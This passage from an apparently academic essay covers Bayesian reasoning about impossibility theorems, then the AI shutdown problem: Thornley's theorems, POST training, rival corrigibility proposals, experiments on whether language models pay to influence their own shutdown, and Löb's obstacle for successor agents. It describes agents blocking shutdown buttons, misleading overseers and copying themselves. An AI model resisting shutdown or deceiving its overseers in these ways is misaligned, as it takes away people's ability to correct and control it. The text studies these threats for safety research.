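*The Duhem Problem* gives another example of this danger. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a multiple of hydrogen's. The measured value for chlorine was 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout blamed the measurements. The philosophers Howson and Urbach defended him with a calculation like Dorling's. The probability of Prout's hypothesis falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements were accurate enough falls from 0.6 to 0.073. But Prout's hypothesis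 was false, and chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical of it. The calculation may show that Prout was reasonable given what he believed, but it could not correct his excessive initial confidence in the hypothesis.

Mayo is right that the method can't supply its own starting points, but some are easier to defend than others. For example, Laplace had shown that under one attractive class of rival theories, the moon would speed up far too much unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Scientists could argue from results like that when they judged how many rivals could explain the observation.

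Michael Strevens proposed a simpler account in 2001. He assumed that the evidence affects the hypotheses only by showing that they are not all true. To apply this assumption to Dorling's starting probabilities, we delete the first row of the table and rescale the other three without weighting them. Newton's theory then falls to 0.78 and the auxiliary hypothesis to 0.13. With the starting probabilities swapped, the theory falls to 0.13 and the auxiliary hypothesis only to 0.78, so the theory takes most of the blame, whereas in Dorling's calculation the auxiliary hypothesis does. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. The moon example supports their objection, because the assumption discards the information about rival theories that mainly determined Dorling's result.

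### Applying the method to a theorem

Strevens's assumption is much more plausible for an impossibility theorem, because there is no observation for rival theories to explain. Suppose that all we learn from the proof is that the premises are not all true. Let A be the statement that they are all true, and let P(i) be the probability of premise i before we see the proof. Its probability afterwards is

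(P(i) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)).

Premise i is true whenever A is, so the probability that i is true but A is false is P(i) − P(A). We divide by 1 − P(A) because that is the probability that A is false.

Suppose three independent premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The probability that all three are true, P(A), is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.486. Once the theorem rules out A, the probability of each of the first two premises falls to 0.414/0.514, or about 0.81, and that of the third falls to 0.114/0.514, or about 0.22. Someone who thought the third premise was probably true should now think it is probably false, but still be fairly confident in the other two.

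But the proof didn't single out the third premise. It multiplies the probability that each premise is false by the same number, 1/(1 − P(A)), or about 1.95 here, so it can never change their order. That probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19 for each of the first two premises and from 0.4 to 0.78 for the third. The third was four times as likely to be false as either of the others before the proof, and it still is. If all three premises had started with a probability of 0.9, they would all have fallen to about 0.63, and we would have no more reason to reject one than another.

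A Bayesian who learns only that the premises conflict therefore agrees with Dardashti that the theorem does not determine which one to give up. How the person ranks the premises by probability depends entirely on what they believed beforehand. Someone who says that a theorem refutes Completeness must already have thought Completeness the least probable premise, and to know whether they are right, we have to ask why they thought so.

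The result about order does not depend on the premises being independent. Independence matters only for calculating P(A), which could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 with the same three starting probabilities, depending on how the premises are related. The third premise ends up with a probability of one third if P(A) is 0.4, and zero if P(A) is 0.6, because in that case it could be true only if the other two were as well.

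The formula also shows why rejecting only the weakest premise can be risky. In the independent case, the third premise has a 0.78 probability of being false, but the probability that it is the only false one is 0.324/0.514, or about 0.63. The probability that at least two premises are false is 0.16.

### Learning a fact of logic

Giving A a probability of 0.486 is odd. The premises contradict one another, so A was never possible, and standard probability theory requires a probability of zero for anything logic rules out. If P(A) is zero, the formula leaves the probability of every premise unchanged, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would learn nothing from the proof.

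Bayesians often defend the standard requirement with bets. Someone who gives three premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 should be willing to pay 89, 89 and 59 cents for three tickets that each pay a dollar if the corresponding premise is true. Together the tickets cost $2.37. If the premises are inconsistent, at most two tickets can pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose at least 37 cents.

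In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber tried to adapt Bayesian theory to people who don't know all of logic. He asked how Einstein could gain confidence in general relativity from the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein was already certain of the drift, so it could not raise the probability of anything. He discovered that general relativity implied the drift. But that implication is a fact of logic and mathematics, and standard Bayesian theory requires him to have been certain of it from the start.

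Garber suggested using probability theory more like a pocket calculator than a complete scientific robot, entering only the statements we are interested in. We treat "A implies B" as a single unit with no internal structure, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1 like any other uncertain statement. To make it behave like an implication, Garber added one condition: if A is true and A implies B, then B must have probability 1. He proved that we can still be uncertain about practically every such statement under this condition.

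Once we allow this, we can treat "these premises imply a contradiction" as something a person may learn. Garber's condition ensures that when they learn it, the probability of A drops to zero. The probabilities of the individual premises then follow the formula, provided the person did not think a contradiction more likely in some of the remaining cases than in others.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops an older idea of Ian Hacking's and answers the argument from bets more directly. On this view, a choice is irrational only if another option is better in every world that the person has not yet ruled out. Before reading the proof, the ticket buyer has not ruled out a world in which all three premises are true and all three tickets pay, so the purchase need not be irrational. Reading the proof rules out one of the eight possible combinations of true and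 false premises, much as seeing rain rules out the worlds in which it is dry. Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which no theorist has.

Pettigrew also notes that learning that one statement implies another means learning more than that the first is not true while the second is false. Einstein was certain that Mercury's orbit drifted, so he had already excluded the possibility that his theory was true and the orbit did not drift. But he still had to learn that his theory implied the drift. A theorist may likewise learn more from a proof of inconsistency than that the premises are not all true. Suppose she thinks that contradictions are more likely to turn up where Completeness is false than where Transitivity is. The proof will then count more heavily against Completeness than the formula allows, and it could even change how the premises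 rank by probability. But she would need a reason for that opinion from outside the proof.

None of this determines what probabilities to start with. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that Hacking's approach relaxes the usual rules until somebody proves an implication, but leaves open how confident to be before then. The paper gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including unproved mathematical conjectures, and refines those probabilities over time. This could help assess whether some premises are consistent, but not how likely a particular agent is to have complete preferences, because that depends mostly on the agent.

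Philosophers have not settled how to model logical learning. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot explain how old evidence supports new theories. More recently, Wolfgang Schwarz has written that it is not obvious whether anyone can find a realistic model of reasoners who lack instant access to everything they know. But people do change their minds when they read proofs, and the formula assumes only that they can sensibly have given A some probability beforehand. The unsolved problem gives us reason to distrust the exact numbers, but not a good reason to ignore how doubtful each premise was.

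### Premises that people want

A more basic difficulty is that some premises are not factual claims. If the designer in the shutdown example assigns neutrality the number 0.9, it is unclear what that number measures. It cannot be the probability that the agent is neutral, because the agent does not exist yet and the designer will partly decide what it is like. If it measures how much she wants neutrality, the rules of probability do not apply to it.

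The best reply is to find a nearby claim that does have a probability, such as "the agent this team builds will be neutral" or "designers are right to want neutrality". The first works well for an outsider forecasting what the team will do, but it helps the team less because the probability depends on their own decision. If they set out to build an agent with preferential gaps, Completeness will probably be false of it, but they can't use that as a reason for the decision. The second claim can't replace neutrality in the proof, because an agent that ought to be neutral may still have complete preferences and not be neutral, so there would be no contradiction. People can use the same condition to describe an agent, to state how a rational agent must behave, or to specify what they intend to build, and the formula suits only the first use.

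Even in science, deciding what to believe differs from deciding what to do. *The Duhem Problem* gives the example of Maxwell, who kept working on theories after they had failed tests because he hoped they would eventually succeed. A scientist might also work on a theory to refute it. Neither choice depends simply on which hypothesis is most probable.

An account of design choices would therefore need to include how bad each outcome would be, as well as its probability given each design. Each design would violate a particular set of premises. Suppose the designer thinks that an agent without complete preferences has a 30% chance of doing its job badly, a loss of 10 units, and that an agent without neutrality has a 5% chance of resisting shutdown, a loss of 100. The expected losses are 3 and 5, so she should give up Completeness. If doing the job badly would instead be a loss of 20 units, the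 first expected loss rises to 6 and she should give up neutrality, even though her probabilities haven't changed.

Such an account also could not use drawbacks to judge factual premises. If a premise is about how people reason, the trouble it would cause us if true is no evidence that it is false. When some premises are factual and others are design choices, we would first have to estimate the probabilities of the factual ones, and only then compare the drawbacks of the designs that remain possible.

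The bad outcomes also need a common scale, and a company that sells an agent may weigh poor performance against resistance to shutdown differently from the people who have to live with it. Probability theory does not determine whose scale to use. To get her figure of 30%, the designer would have to find out how well an agent with preferential gaps can do its job, because the proof shows only that the premises conflict.

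## The shutdown problem and the premise a designer can make false

Someone building an agent can choose a premise and make it false, whereas an astronomer has to find out which hypothesis is false. Some theorists therefore hold that the premise to reject is the one a designer can make false with acceptable drawbacks. Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. Descriptive decision theory is the study of how actual agents behave, normative decision theory of how rational agents behave, and constructive decision theory of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build them.

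A designer can choose which condition of an impossibility theorem to make her agent violate. An agent that satisfies all the conditions of Thornley's theorems will sometimes interfere with its shutdown button. So the designer can't be more confident that her agent will leave the button alone than that it violates at least one condition.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong posed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the system changes. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.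 The paper proves that such agents often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 5 if somebody presses the button and 8 if nobody does. It then gains 0.03 in expected utility for every percentage point by which it lowers the chance of a press. If the figures were reversed, it would gain by raising that chance. It has no motive either way only if the two figures are exactly equal, and any small change in its prospects would make them unequal.

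Thornley showed that giving up the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility is not enough, because weaker conditions cause the same problem. He also showed when an agent with an incentive to interfere will act on it.

### A preference about the button leads to interference

The First Theorem concerns a situation with three available actions. If the agent chooses Leave, people keep control of the button, and the agent believes that they will press it at the next timestep with probability g. Prevent lowers this probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. The three actions affect nothing else, so interfering is free. The theorem has six conditions:

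- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else it could choose.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next timestep after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action amounts to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
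- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes in a lottery, it does not care about moving probability from one to the other.
- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects after a press. The theorem shows that the agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

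In the proof, U and P each have three versions, one for each action the agent might have taken. The versions of each differ only in that action, so the two indifference conditions make the agent indifferent among the versions of U and among the versions of P. Transitivity then ensures that an agent that prefers U to P in one version prefers it in all three. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a lottery with a smaller chance of P. Prevent gives the smallest chance, and by Backward Induction the agent recognises this, so it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Given Thornley's link between strict preference and choice, it chooses Prevent every time. The proof for Cause works the same way.

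The six conditions don't include completeness, so the theorem also applies to agents with preferential gaps. But it implies interference only for agents that have a preference between U and P.

### Useful agents usually have such a preference

The Second Theorem shows how hard it is to avoid having one. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and extends the earlier argument about s, l1 and l2 to all lotteries. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between X and Y. Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that if it prefers some lottery to X, it also prefers that lottery to Y, and if it prefers X to some lottery, it also prefers Y to that lottery. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

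Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. Among trajectories of the same length, it always prefers more facts. The six short trajectories and six long ones make 36 pairs with one of each length.

Suppose the agent lacks a preference between three facts in a short trajectory and two in a long one. It must then prefer a long trajectory with three, four or five facts to the short one with three, and prefer that short one to a long trajectory with one fact or none. So it can lack a preference between each short trajectory and at most one long one, and between each long trajectory and at most one short one. That allows at most 6 pairs without a preference. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length to the other, and the First Theorem implies that it will interfere with the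 button if it faces that choice.

A real agent's preferences may not be this simple. The example shows that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, then the more finely it distinguishes between outcomes of the same length, the more often it will care about when it shuts down.

### Patient agents will pay to interfere

Interfering with a button normally takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. The Third Theorem shows that this loss often won't deter a patient agent.

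The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. A utility measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The theorem also assumes Pareto Indifference, which means that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. We can then write a trajectory as a list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, in which the agent gets 6 at timestep 1 and 2 at timestep 2, and somebody presses the button at timestep 3.

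The last condition is Patience. For some amounts e, ke and le, the agent would give up e at an earlier timestep to gain ke at a later one, and it would turn down an extra e earlier if that cost it le later. Now compare a trajectory in which the agent carries on with one that is identical until somebody presses the button. By Completeness, there are three cases:

- If the agent prefers to carry on, Transitivity implies that it would rather lose e and carry on, with ke more later, than keep e and shut down. It will pay e to prevent the press.
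- If it prefers to shut down, Transitivity implies that it would rather shut down than gain e and carry on, with le less later. It will forgo e to cause the press.
- If it is indifferent, both results follow.

The more patient the agent is, the smaller k and l can be, and so the more it will sacrifice early on for a given difference later.

In the example, one unit of utility is one fact. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at timestep 2 than 50 at timestep 1, which doesn't require much patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after a timestep in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 50 facts to avoid shutting down at timestep 2, and could use all the resources it would have spent discovering them to protect itself.

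### Two questions for each condition

Thornley uses the theorems to guide the design of agents. For each condition, he asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable, meaning that it shuts down when people want it to.

The three theorems have nine conditions between them. The table gives his published answers and the support he offers for each.

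| Condition | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that keep it shutdownable? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes, to some extent | not reliably | a long argument |
| Patience | only by being less useful | partly | an argument from the Third Theorem |
| Option Set Independence | perhaps | only partly | two sentences that cite earlier work |
| Completeness | left open | left open | a sentence about work in progress |
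| Backward Induction | probably not | no answer | a sentence |
| Better Chances | probably not | no answer | a sentence |
| Transitivity | perhaps | probably not | half of a sentence |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | perhaps | probably not | the other half |
| Pareto Indifference | no answer | no answer | none |

Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes, and called his examination cursory. One of his better-developed arguments is about patience. Designers could make an agent impatient by giving it less reward for later achievements. But an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give something up to interfere, and an agent with none would be almost useless. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

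Some of the short verdicts are less well supported. Thornley dismisses violations of Backward Induction because an agent that violated it "wouldn't think even one timestep ahead". But an agent could violate the condition and still think many steps ahead, by choosing a whole plan at the start and carrying it out without working backwards from predictions about its later choices. This undermines Thornley's reason for ruling out the violation, though it doesn't show that the violation would make the agent safe.

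The verdict on Transitivity applies only to the First Theorem. Transitivity is a more promising premise to make false in the Second. In the earlier example of three trajectories, the agent with intransitive indifference was useful and neutral. It also had the same strict preferences as the agent that violates Completeness, so if one is a good design, the other should be too.

### Why Thornley chose Completeness

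*The shutdown problem* leaves open which premise to drop, but Thornley argues for dropping Completeness in his talk and in later papers. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The agent that violates Completeness in the earlier example has this pattern of preferences.

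The gap has to be much wider than most human ones. Someone undecided between accountancy and the circus would choose the circus if it offered enough money, but a POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. Thornley sees no reason why such gaps should have a maximum size.

He also defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that chooses randomly between s and l1, and between s and l2, but always takes l2 over l1, therefore has incomplete preferences by this definition. The definition rules out blaming Transitivity instead, and it gives designers something they can train and measure.

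He chooses Completeness mainly because the alternatives require the agent to learn something complicated. Designers would ideally train an agent always to do what people want, or at least to dislike resisting shutdown. Both goals depend on human preferences. For example, an agent that delays shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that delays it by satisfying its user is not. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Designers can't reliably check what the agent has learned, and it might start working against them during training.

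The length of a trajectory is much easier to observe, so designers can reward the agent accurately. POST also does not require the agent to have good goals. Thornley considers an agent that always prefers whichever of two same-length trajectories has more paperclips, and argues that even this agent would not resist shutdown. He therefore presents POST as a third line of defence in case the other two fail.

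The agent's preferences must also stay incomplete. Critics worry that other people could exploit the agent through a series of trades, and that it would complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes an agent's preferences depend on the past, but he answers that a designer only needs to know that it is possible. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it means designers must also train the agent to stick to its plans.

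### To leave the button or block it

An agent with no preference about shutdown may still interfere with it. If the agent chooses at random between options it has no preference between, and interfering has no downside, it will sometimes interfere. Thornley's proposal therefore relies on interference having a downside for the agent. *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* uses a choice between leaving the button alone and blocking access to it to explain how this works.

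| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown at timestep 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total utility in that case | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of shutdown at timestep 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility in that case | 3 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Blocking the button reduces utility by one unit at timestep 1. It has the higher expected utility only because it makes the longer trajectory more likely. Blocking gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while leaving the button alone gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore block the button.

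But Leave is better by one unit whenever shutdown happens. Thornley says that one lottery timestep-dominates another if it is at least as good given shutdown at each timestep, and better given shutdown at some timestep. He wants agents to prefer any option that timestep-dominates another. Such an agent chooses Leave, because it ignores the probability of shutdown at each timestep and considers only how well it would do in each case.

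He expects all resistance to shutdown to follow this pattern, because resources used to resist can't be used for anything else. The principle doesn't settle the choice if resisting also has a benefit. Suppose the agent blocks the button by moving to a faster computer, which raises its total utility to 4 if it shuts down at timestep 3. Blocking is then worse if the agent shuts down early but better if it shuts down late, so neither option dominates.

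Training an agent to follow this principle directly is hard because the agent's lotteries depend on its beliefs about what will happen, which designers can't easily observe. The talk suggests adapting an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If an agent has no preference between winning a prize when one gate opens and winning the same prize when another opens, it treats the two events as equally likely. Designers could reward the agent for choosing evenly between the gates to train it to give each a probability of one half.

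By 2025 Thornley had taken a less direct route, proving that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent behaves roughly as you might if you were certain that you could not affect your chance of dying at each moment. If the proof applies to real agents, designers can train them to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and expect them not to give anything up for a longer life.

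### Other ways out

Rival proposals give up other conditions, or keep them all and give up neutrality. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong suggested adding a correction to the agent's utility so that it always expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. If it expects 5 after a press and 8 otherwise, the correction adds 3 to the utility of a press. Designers can then keep an ordinary utility function and don't have to find the exact balance by hand. The correction changes with the agent's prospects, and Thornley classifies such agents as violating Option Set Independence. He thinks the idea has some promise, but notes that Soares and his co-authors found several ways in which these agents fail to be shutdownable. One drawback is that an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it.

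The most direct approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering, since this targets the behaviour people worry about. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley has two objections. First, an agent penalised until it stops blocking access to the button could still mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Training against each method might only teach it a list of particular things to avoid. Second, even a general dislike might be too weak. It could prevent interference throughout training and then give way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

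Thorstad thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is. When his dog finds something disgusting, it would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. Once they ask, obeying and resisting are no longer equivalent ways of reaching the same outcome, so the agent has no reason to be indifferent between them. He thinks designers would need to train a special aversion to interfering only if the agent were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and to ignore requests to stop.

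Thorstad's objection is fair against anyone who uses the theorems to show that agents will probably resist shutdown, but it is weaker against Thornley, who uses them in design. A designer may want a third line of defence in case an agent has not learned to care about what people want, even if she thinks such agents are unlikely.

In 2025, Aran Nayebi proposed ranking an agent's objectives, with deference to people and keeping the off-switch accessible ahead of the task. This also violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A strict ranking addresses the worry that the agent's dislike of interfering will be too weak, because no success at the task can outweigh a higher-ranked objective. But the designer still has to specify what counts as interfering.

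In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the agent uncertain about its goal. The agent treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4, and shutting down is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 1. If it defers to a person who knows what the plan is worth, it gets 6 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 3. So it has a reason to keep the off-switch working.

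This agent can satisfy all nine conditions. After a request to shut down, it prefers that the button be pressed, so it will try to bring about its own shutdown, as the First Theorem implies. Thorstad accepts this result and drops the requirement that agents never cause the button to be pressed, because he thinks we may want an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The proposal depends on what the agent believes about the person. In the example, if the agent believes the person decides wrongly more than 40% of the time, it expects to do better by going ahead without them. If it becomes certain that its plan is worth 6, it gains nothing by deferring.

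Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) would give the agent the goal of shutting down and make useful work the way to achieve it. The agent then has no motive to resist when people want to turn it off. This proposal can also keep all nine conditions, but it abandons neutrality completely. It works only if the agent believes that doing the job is its best way to get somebody to press the button. Otherwise the agent has a motive to find a quicker way, perhaps by behaving so badly that people switch it off.

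### Training agents to be neutral

Unlike most of its rivals, Thornley's proposal has been tested on trained agents. Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced the training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) and used it on simple agents moving around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

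In the grid experiments, an agent collects coins before it shuts down and can step on a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, but can reach a coin worth 4 only after pressing it. The ideal POST agent presses the button half the time and, whether or not it presses, takes the best coins it can reach before shutdown.

To train this behaviour, the researchers put the agent in the same grid 32 times and reduced its reward for repeating a length. On the i-th attempt, a coin of value c earns

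λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer life, since a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1 before the discount. Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.8. On the second attempt, repeating the first length multiplies the reward by 0.89, while switching multiplies it by 1.12. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing at random.

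The researchers measured neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two. The usefulness score is the fraction of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. For language models, written tasks with numerical scores replaced the coins. The table gives results on new grids and new tasks from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. PPO and A2C are standard methods for training agents by reward.

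| Agent | Neutrality without the method | Neutrality with it | Usefulness without the method | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The researchers were surprised that the neutral grid agents were more useful than the ordinary ones. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, but worse on new ones. The researchers suggest that random choices stopped the neutral agents from learning their training grids too closely.

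The training set for the language models had 2,048 prompts. Each described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long trajectory. Qwen gave the long trajectories an average probability of 0.995 before training and 0.487 after. Both models almost never chose the worse result for a given length.

These scores show that the models learned what the researchers had trained them to do. A further test is more informative because it measured whether the models would accept a lower score to influence their own shutdown, a choice they had not seen in training. One of its 500 prompts concerned drafting a speech for a mayor. The model had a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a draft scoring 9. It could change these chances to 30% and 70%, but its draft would then score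 one point less in either case. Like choosing Block over Leave, changing the chances raises the expected score, here from 6 to 6.5, but makes the draft worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

Before training, Qwen gave paying to influence shutdown an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. Training lowered Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. Increased randomness alone would not explain these drops, because it would have moved Llama's average up toward one half.

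Thornley's theory requires an agent that never pays such costs, but Qwen still has a 0.30 probability of paying them. If Qwen samples its answers from these probabilities, it will pay in about three cases out of ten. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay. The trained model's safety therefore depends on how people run it.

The researchers also ran three sets of control prompts. When influencing shutdown had no downside, Qwen became close to indifferent, as the theory predicts for an agent with no preference about length. When influencing shutdown improved the result at every length, Qwen favoured it. Llama was still reluctant, which suggests that it had learned, in part, to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

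In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, Cullen and colleagues described the interference as influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often the model chose this from 91% to 47% on 100 prompts. All these tests spell out the options and their consequences, so they don't show whether a model would recognise and refuse an opportunity to resist shutdown during a long task. The researchers plan to use more complex environments and to test the claim that POST is easier to train reliably than good goals are, which is a large part of the case for choosing Completeness.

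### Whether the cost is bearable

Thorstad objects that the experiments' measure of usefulness hides what an agent loses by being neutral. In one example, an agent has two timesteps but can press a button to get three more, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because each collects as many coins as possible for the length it has chosen. The neutral agent would still choose the short trajectory half the time if it offered one coin and the long one offered a thousand.

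He compares this with a bad argument for not paying tax. Either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and in each case you would be better off with the money, so you should not pay. The argument leaves out the effect of paying on whether you go to jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

The comparison also shows why this drawback is hard to avoid. In the choice between Leave and Block, the agent leaves the button alone because it ignores this same effect. Designers can't make the agent consider length in tasks where a longer run would be valuable and ignore it where the agent might resist shutdown, unless they can tell the agent which situation it is in. They would then again face the difficulty of specifying what counts as resistance.

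Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but they reject it as a target because an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer trajectory, which is the preference they are trying to avoid. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, since they act like agents that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. Acting this way loses nothing when people decide how long the agent runs. The loss is greatest in jobs where the agent itself has to secure more time. Nobody has yet measured how much worse neutral agents do in such jobs, although Cullen and colleagues plan to.

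Whether that loss is worth accepting also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad thinks designers who are pessimistic about this accept too large a loss in performance. A designer who agrees could keep Completeness and rely on the agent to respect what people ask. She has a stronger reason to give up Completeness if she doubts that she can train such respect.

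## Agents that trust their successors and the choice to change the formalism

A designer who trains an agent to be neutral about shutdown also needs it to stay neutral. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build other agents could remove any property it has a motive to remove. Researchers therefore study which properties tile, meaning that they persist from an agent to its successors. Their early work described agents that act only on proof, and it led to the Löbian obstacle. Some researchers have concluded that this formal framework is at fault, although the obstacle is easy to read as a proof that no agent can trust a successor as capable as itself. These researchers are changing what Dardashti calls the mathematical structure.

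### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and suppose that T includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can encode statements as numbers, so some statements of T are about what T proves. Write □φ for the claim that T proves the statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Anyone who trusts T believes, for every φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. But by Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only when it already proves φ.

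The derivation uses three facts about T:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X.
- T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y.
- T proves □X → □□X.

It also uses a self-referential sentence. For any φ, logicians can construct a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to □L → φ. In effect, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

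1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □φ, from line 3, because □L implies □□L.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Kurt Gödel's result that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

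### A parent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to an agent that takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Suppose this agent, the parent, is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict exactly what the successor will do, so it has to reason from the rule:

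1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, and the parent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for an action only if T proves that the action is safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including those that destroy what the agent is supposed to protect, so the parent can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

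The argument depends on at least seven premises:

- Strength: T includes ordinary arithmetic, so the three facts hold.
- Soundness: everything T proves is true, and some possible action is unsafe.
- Shared system: the successor acts on proofs in T, as the parent does.
- Unpredictability: the parent can't work out in advance which actions the successor will take.
- Direct safety: the parent has to establish that the successor's actions will be safe, and not just that the successor will have proofs of their safety.
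- Trust through proof: the parent approves only what it can prove in T to be safe.
- Approval: the parent approves the successor.

The aim is for a parent agent to approve a successor whose actions it cannot fully predict. This unpredictability is known as the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defend it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by arguing that if a parent could check everything its successor would do, it would already know those actions, so the successor would not be any smarter.

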